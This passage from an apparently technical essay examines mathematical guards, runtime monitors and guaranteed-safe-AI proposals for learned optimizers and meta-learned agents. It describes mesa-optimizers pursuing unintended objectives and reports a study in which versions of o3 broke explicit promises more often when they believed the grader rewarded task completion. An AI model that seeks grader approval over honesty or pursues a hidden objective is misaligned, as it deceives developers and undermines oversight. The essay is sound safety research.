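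TRUST also reuses its validation examples, which can make later candidates look better than they are. The theorem assumes that the user has set a large enough correction for this, but Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right value from data. In one set of runs, the share of accepted changes that failed to improve the score was 23.3% with no correction, 10% with the default correction and zero with three times the default.

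### Limiting a learned update inside a network

*Reference-Tail Trust* (RTT; Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) guards changes to a network's internal state while it computes a prediction, with the network's weights fixed. RTT guarantees a limit on how far the final prediction can depart from the original network's, whatever the correct answer is. In the main experiment, the network assigns scientific papers in a citation graph to subject areas, and a learned module proposes changes in the later half of its 32 layers.

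RTT sets two limits. For every paper i and every subject c, the new probability must satisfy

p_new(i, c) ≥ e^(−H)·p_old(i, c)

The main experiment uses H = 1, so a subject that had a probability of 90% must keep at least 33%. The other limit applies to a whole call, which covers 4,096 papers. The average cross-entropy loss over the call may rise by at most 0.05, whatever the correct subjects are. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct subject.

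RTT calculates how much damage each proposed change could cause after passing through the remaining layers, and a learned optimizer selects changes that fit within the budget. A separate checker then recalculates the bounds for the steps actually taken. If the check fails, the checker tries a more precise calculation. If that fails too, RTT discards all changes and returns the original network's prediction. The guarantee requires correct bounds on how the remaining layers respond to changes, including rounding errors. It does not require correct labels, a good learned module or data from a familiar distribution.

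In an audit of 2,048 calls, the checker approved 2,035 at once and six after the more precise calculation. RTT fell back on the original network in the other seven. The next table shows the average reduction in loss and the number of calls in which the loss rose by more than 0.002.

| Method | Average reduction in loss | Calls with a rise above 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned update without RTT | 0.0039 | 159 |
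| Learned correction of the output only | 0.0056 | 14 |
| RTT, budget 0.05 | 0.0065 | 12 |
| RTT, budget 0.002 | 0.0020 | 0 |

RTT made the learned update safer and more useful, but the gains are small. It reduced the loss by 0.0065, which raises the probability of the correct subject by about 0.65% of its value. Correcting only the output, under the same limits, achieved most of this gain and took 1.25 times as long as the original network, compared with 1.42 times for RTT. On a separate stream of shifted data, an unguarded update raised the loss by 0.038 per shifted call. RTT raised it by 0.0004 and fell back on the original network for 6.1% of calls.

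The limits still allow individual predictions to change completely. If all papers count equally, 204 of the 4,096 could use their full allowance of H = 1 within one call. This would matter more if the outputs were an agent's action probabilities. With H = 1, an action that the original policy took 1% of the time could rise to 64%, because the rule limits how much probability the old choices lose and restricts new ones only indirectly. Lowering H to 0.05 would cap the same action at about 6%. Even then, the guarantee would apply to each decision separately, so small changes in many decisions could still lead the agent into situations that the original policy would rarely have reached.

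## Which conditions of the proofs meta-learned agents do not meet

RTT guards changes to a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Some meta-learned agents do all their learning in their activations. *Finding online neural update rules by learning to remember* (Gregor, 2020) describes training a recurrent network on many changing environments to find one fixed set of weights that can handle them all. Whatever the agent then learns about a new environment has to go into its activations. Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in their prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

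One can write this kind of learning as

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, oₜ; φ)

where h is the activations, o is the latest observation, including any reward, and φ is the weights that meta-training produced. This looks much like a learned optimizer with h in place of the point x. The theorem behind Discovered Policy Optimisation does not apply here, because it covers explicit policy updates. The optimizer proofs rely on five conditions that such an agent usually doesn't meet.

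| Condition | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|
| A known objective that one can evaluate at any point | The loss guard compares the losses at two points |
| A step that one can reject before it takes effect | Both guards discard bad proposals |
| A fallback that is safe from any starting point | Safe-L2O can always return to its averaged operator |
| A solution that stays put | Each fallback step reduces the distance to the same x* |
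| A limit that matters more than the path | The convergence theorems allow terrible early steps |

### A known objective

The user of an optimizer supplies the function f, so a guard can evaluate it. An agent's objective is its expected return in the current environment, which nobody can compute without knowing that environment. For example, if an agent has to find out which of two buttons gives a reward, nobody can evaluate its current policy exactly without already knowing which button it is. Designers can do so during meta-training because they built the environments, but not afterwards. The condition is easier to restore for prediction tasks. If a prompt contains 40 labelled examples, a guard can hold back ten of them and measure whether the model's predictions improve as it reads the others.

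Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2021) found in *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules* that trying to recover an objective from the learning rule itself can fail. In their networks, each neuron holds several numbers instead of one. A small set of meta-trained matrices determines how signals travel forward and backward and how the connections change. The network never receives a gradient. Its last layer gets the correct answer as an input, which the learned rule uses to update the connections.

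To check whether this was gradient descent in disguise, Sandler and colleagues used a symmetry test. If every weight change Δwᵢ equals −γ∂L/∂wᵢ for some smooth loss L, then

∂Δwᵢ/∂wⱼ = ∂Δwⱼ/∂wᵢ

because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. They computed both sides for a network with 204 forward weights and biases that was learning a simple logical function. The two sides differed by more than numerical error could explain, so in general no loss exists whose gradient the rule follows.

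The rule also failed in ways already known from learned optimizers. Versions meta-trained on two-layer networks diverged on a four-layer network. A rule whose meta-training covered at most 50 steps learned faster than SGD at first, but SGD had caught up after about 100 steps and kept improving.

A rule that fails the symmetry test can still converge. The rule that adds η(−x + y, −x − y) to the point (x, y) fails because the first change rises with y and the second falls with x. But each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 − 2η + 2η², so the point spirals in to the origin for any η between 0 and 1.

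Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that a wide class of effective rules resembles this one. Natural gradient descent moves in the direction −M⁻¹∇L, where M is a symmetric matrix with vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero v. Such a matrix can tilt the gradient, but by less than 90°. Let y be −∇L and let g be any update direction less than 90° from y, so that a small step along g lowers the loss. Then the matrix

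M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + …

where the vectors u span the directions perpendicular to g, satisfies Mg = y. The update is therefore g = −M⁻¹∇L, which is natural gradient descent. In the spiral example, g at the point (1, 0) is (−1, −1). The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) turns it into (−1, 0), the negative gradient of (x² + y²)/2.

The result covers learning in continuous time and in small enough discrete steps. Shoji and colleagues name in-context learning as one case, treating a network's layers as time steps. The loss may even rise for a while, as long as it is always lower m steps later. Its average over the next m steps then falls at every step, and the result can be applied to that average instead. They conjecture that any sequence of updates that improves a loss overall can take this form.

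The two papers are compatible, because Sandler and colleagues explicitly left open whether their rule was gradient descent with an unusual metric, and M provides such a metric. But the theorem doesn't help in building a guard, because it assumes a loss that the rule already reduces. A guard has to test whether a meta-learned agent reduces the loss that people care about. The averaged loss is also awkward to use in a test, since computing it for a proposed state means running the agent for another m steps.

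### A step that one can reject

Undoing an update to activations is technically easy. One can save h before each observation and restore it if the new state fails a test. For a language model, this means deleting text from its context.

The same computation updates what a meta-learned agent has learned and what it has observed, so a safeguard that undoes an update by restoring the old state also erases the observation. A robot that finds a door locked and then has its old state restored will try the door again. It is also unclear what the safeguard should test. The distance between hₜ and hₜ₊₁ is a poor measure of how much the agent's behavior has changed, because very different activation patterns can produce the same behavior and a tiny change in one pattern can reverse a decision. The residual guard can't be applied either, because there is no known operator T on activations whose fixed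 points are the good policies.

A guard can avoid these problems by testing each action before the agent takes it, instead of testing the activations. This doesn't restrict what the agent learns, but it requires a way to predict the action's consequences and a fallback action in case the proposed one fails the test.

### A fallback that is safe from anywhere

Few agents have a fallback as dependable as the one in Safe-L2O. Shutting down is usually safe for a chatbot but not for an aircraft in flight, and even a good emergency controller can recover the system from only some states.

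*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes the black-box simplex architecture, which works with such a limited fallback. The architecture pairs an advanced controller, which nobody needs to understand, with a simple baseline controller. The guard checks only whether the baseline could still bring the system back to safety after the next step or two. If not, the baseline takes over immediately.

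Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second toward an obstacle 65 meters away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. Stopping takes 40 meters. If the learned driver proposes to hold its speed for one second, the car will have 45 meters left and need 40 to stop, so the guard allows it. If the driver proposes to speed up by 2 meters per second over that second, the car will have 44 meters left and need 48.4, so the guard brakes instead.

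This requires the car to be safe only from its current state, which is much easier to meet than safety from every state. But it depends on the assumed braking rate. On ice, the car might slow by only 2 meters per second every second, so it would need 100 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, and the guard would have allowed a crash.

### A solution that stays put

An agent's world may change while it learns, partly because of its own actions. Suppose each step halves the distance to the solution, and the solution then moves by up to 1. The new error is at most half the old one plus 1, so it eventually stays at or below about 2 but may not converge to zero. A bound on this tracking error is the natural replacement for a convergence theorem.

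The reference value μ in Safe-L2O never rises, so if the solution jumps after μ has become tiny, the guard will reject almost every learned step until the fallback has brought the residual down again. Parametrizations with a fading learned term have a similar problem, because the term may have almost vanished by the time the solution moves. Resetting μ or the fading term after each change solves this, and the method still converges as long as the number of resets is finite.

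Recurrent agents are meant to handle change, but their training limits which changes they can handle. Gregor explains that such a network can learn to adapt to changes within the stretch of experience through which meta-training backpropagates. Slower changes provide no such training signal, which is the same horizon problem that learned optimizers have.

The natural-gradient theorem also covers losses that change over time, but its definition of effective learning is then very weak, because it requires only that the loss falls. An agent that learns nothing meets this definition if the task gets easier by itself.

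Jeff Clune's 2019 proposal for AI-generating algorithms, as Gregor summarizes it, is to work toward general AI by meta-learning or evolving the structure of the networks, their learning algorithms and the environments that train them. Learning rules that no person wrote or read would probably be most common in a system like this. The environments would constantly become more complex and diverse, so a failure rate measured on earlier ones would not carry over to later ones.

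### A limit that matters more than the path

People normally use only the last point an optimizer reaches, but an agent acts on every intermediate state. Starting from 8 on x²/2, gradient descent with step size 0.5 has losses of 32, 8, 2 and so on, which add up to about 43. With the single perturbation of 1,000 that the convergent parametrizations allow, the losses add up to about 672,000. Both runs converge to the same point, but if each loss were damage done in the world, the second run would be far worse.

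Conservative bandits and similar methods restore this condition by limiting the total loss as the agent acts. They don't require the agent to converge.

### The right measurement and the wrong objective

A guard certifies only the quantity it measures, so if that quantity is a badly chosen score, the guard can help an agent converge on it. Choosing a better score fixes that problem, but it may not help if the agent has learned to pursue something else.

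Hubinger et al. (2019) introduced the standard terms for this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for outputs that do well on some internal objective, and the base optimizer is the training process that produces it. A learned optimizer that minimizes neural network losses differs from a mesa-optimizer because people train it to optimize and give it the function to minimize. A mesa-optimizer can arise in training for any task because searching helps, and nobody specifies its objective. Hubinger et al. warn that safety properties of the base optimizer may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer, so a proof that training converges would not cover what the trained agent does.

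In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward, so neither a guard that compares rewards nor a statistical test on new mazes with red doors can distinguish them. Either agent could pass 250 such mazes and receive a valid 1.2% bound on its failure rate. The agents behave differently only when the doors are blue. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that this could happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word.

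In 2019 this was mostly theory, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood. There is now some direct evidence about one wrong objective, seeking the approval of the grader that scores a model in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose in a coding task between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.

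| Version of the model | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Training had made the model much more sensitive to its estimate of what the grader would reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers. A guard that accepted updates based on their scores would therefore have let this sensitivity grow.

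These results don't show that the model searches internally for ways to earn reward, which the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which would affect both columns. But the gap between the columns is hard to explain unless the model's beliefs about the grader influenced its choice, and that influence is enough to undermine a guarantee that relies on the grader's score.

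### Guards that need no understanding

There is still a good case for guards, partly because the Safe-L2O theorem assumes nothing about the learner's proposals. Even a network with a harmful objective cannot prevent convergence if the guard computes the residual correctly. Nobody needs to interpret the network's weights, and the same guard works for other networks.

Agents can have similarly general guarantees if we give up on convergence. Suppose each decision is randomly assigned to a baseline policy with probability 99.9% and to the learned agent with probability 0.1%. In an episode of 50 decisions, the probability that the learned agent never acts is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, and the episode then goes exactly as it would have under the baseline. The probability of an accident, or of any other event, can therefore be at most 4.9 percentage points higher than under the baseline, however badly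 the agent has learned. Raising the agent's share of decisions slowly also limits how fast behavior can change, which gives people time to notice a problem.

One can also bound stability. Suppose that, for the same observation, every step shrinks the difference between any two activation states by at least 10%. If a misleading observation disturbs the state, less than 0.003% of the disturbance remains after 100 steps, provided the later observations are unchanged. But the agent forgets useful observations just as quickly. This guarantee and the 99.9% baseline are easy to prove because they leave the learner little influence. With the baseline, the agent makes only one decision in a thousand, so it can't help much.

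### Guaranteed safe AI

A more useful guard would let the agent act freely whenever its actions are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building one from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

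The AI that produces the outputs can remain a black box. In terms of the conditions above, the model and the specification provide something to evaluate before acting, and the verifier can reject a step. The proposal also includes a monitor that compares real observations with the model's predictions and switches to a backup system when they disagree.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and errors accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. One answer is to certify the AI for a short period and then require a new proof.

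The specification may be harder still. People often have to replace a vague concept such as harm with a measurable proxy that usually correlates with it. Strong optimization can break that correlation, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most approaches to AI safety have to formalize their goals somehow.

### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its landing software fail. The proofs did not cover the landing itself, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson argues that biology is harder, because predicting precisely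 what a new virus would do to a person would mean simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell.

Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound but not exact. It can leave many things open as long as it allows for whatever actually happens. In the car example, one could assume only that the brakes slow the car by at least 2 meters per second every second. The guarantee would then hold on ice as well as on dry roads, but the car would have to leave 100 meters at that speed even when the road is dry. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and accepts that this test would also block some useful gene therapies. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests a simpler solution in which a DNA synthesizer could refuse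 every sequence not on a list approved by a biosafety board.

These replies work for some machines, but someone still has to establish that the limits are right. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the proposal only moves the problem from showing that an AI is safe to showing that a model matches the world. This is true, but the move can be worthwhile, because experts can inspect and test a written assumption about brakes far more easily than one hidden in billions of weights.

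In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware" and adds that anyone with a real guarantee would not need a runtime monitor. The second criticism goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong. A more damaging complaint is that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the proposal is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann partly concedes this, saying that power grids and supply chains are good candidates but that natural language is so open that a formal specification of a safe chatbot seems out of reach. The proposal would therefore not cover much of what in-context learners do today.

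### From gatekeepers to verified software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to this line of work. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The initial goals were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifying gatekeepers.

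Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA later also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that it moved £18 million to software tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its eight newest projects, which share £22 million, test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

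Software meets the five conditions much better than an acting agent. People can often write down what a program should do, and that requirement stays the same while the AI works. A proof checker can reject a program before anyone runs it, the old version usually remains available, and it doesn't matter how many bad drafts came first. Getting the requirement right is the hard part. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.
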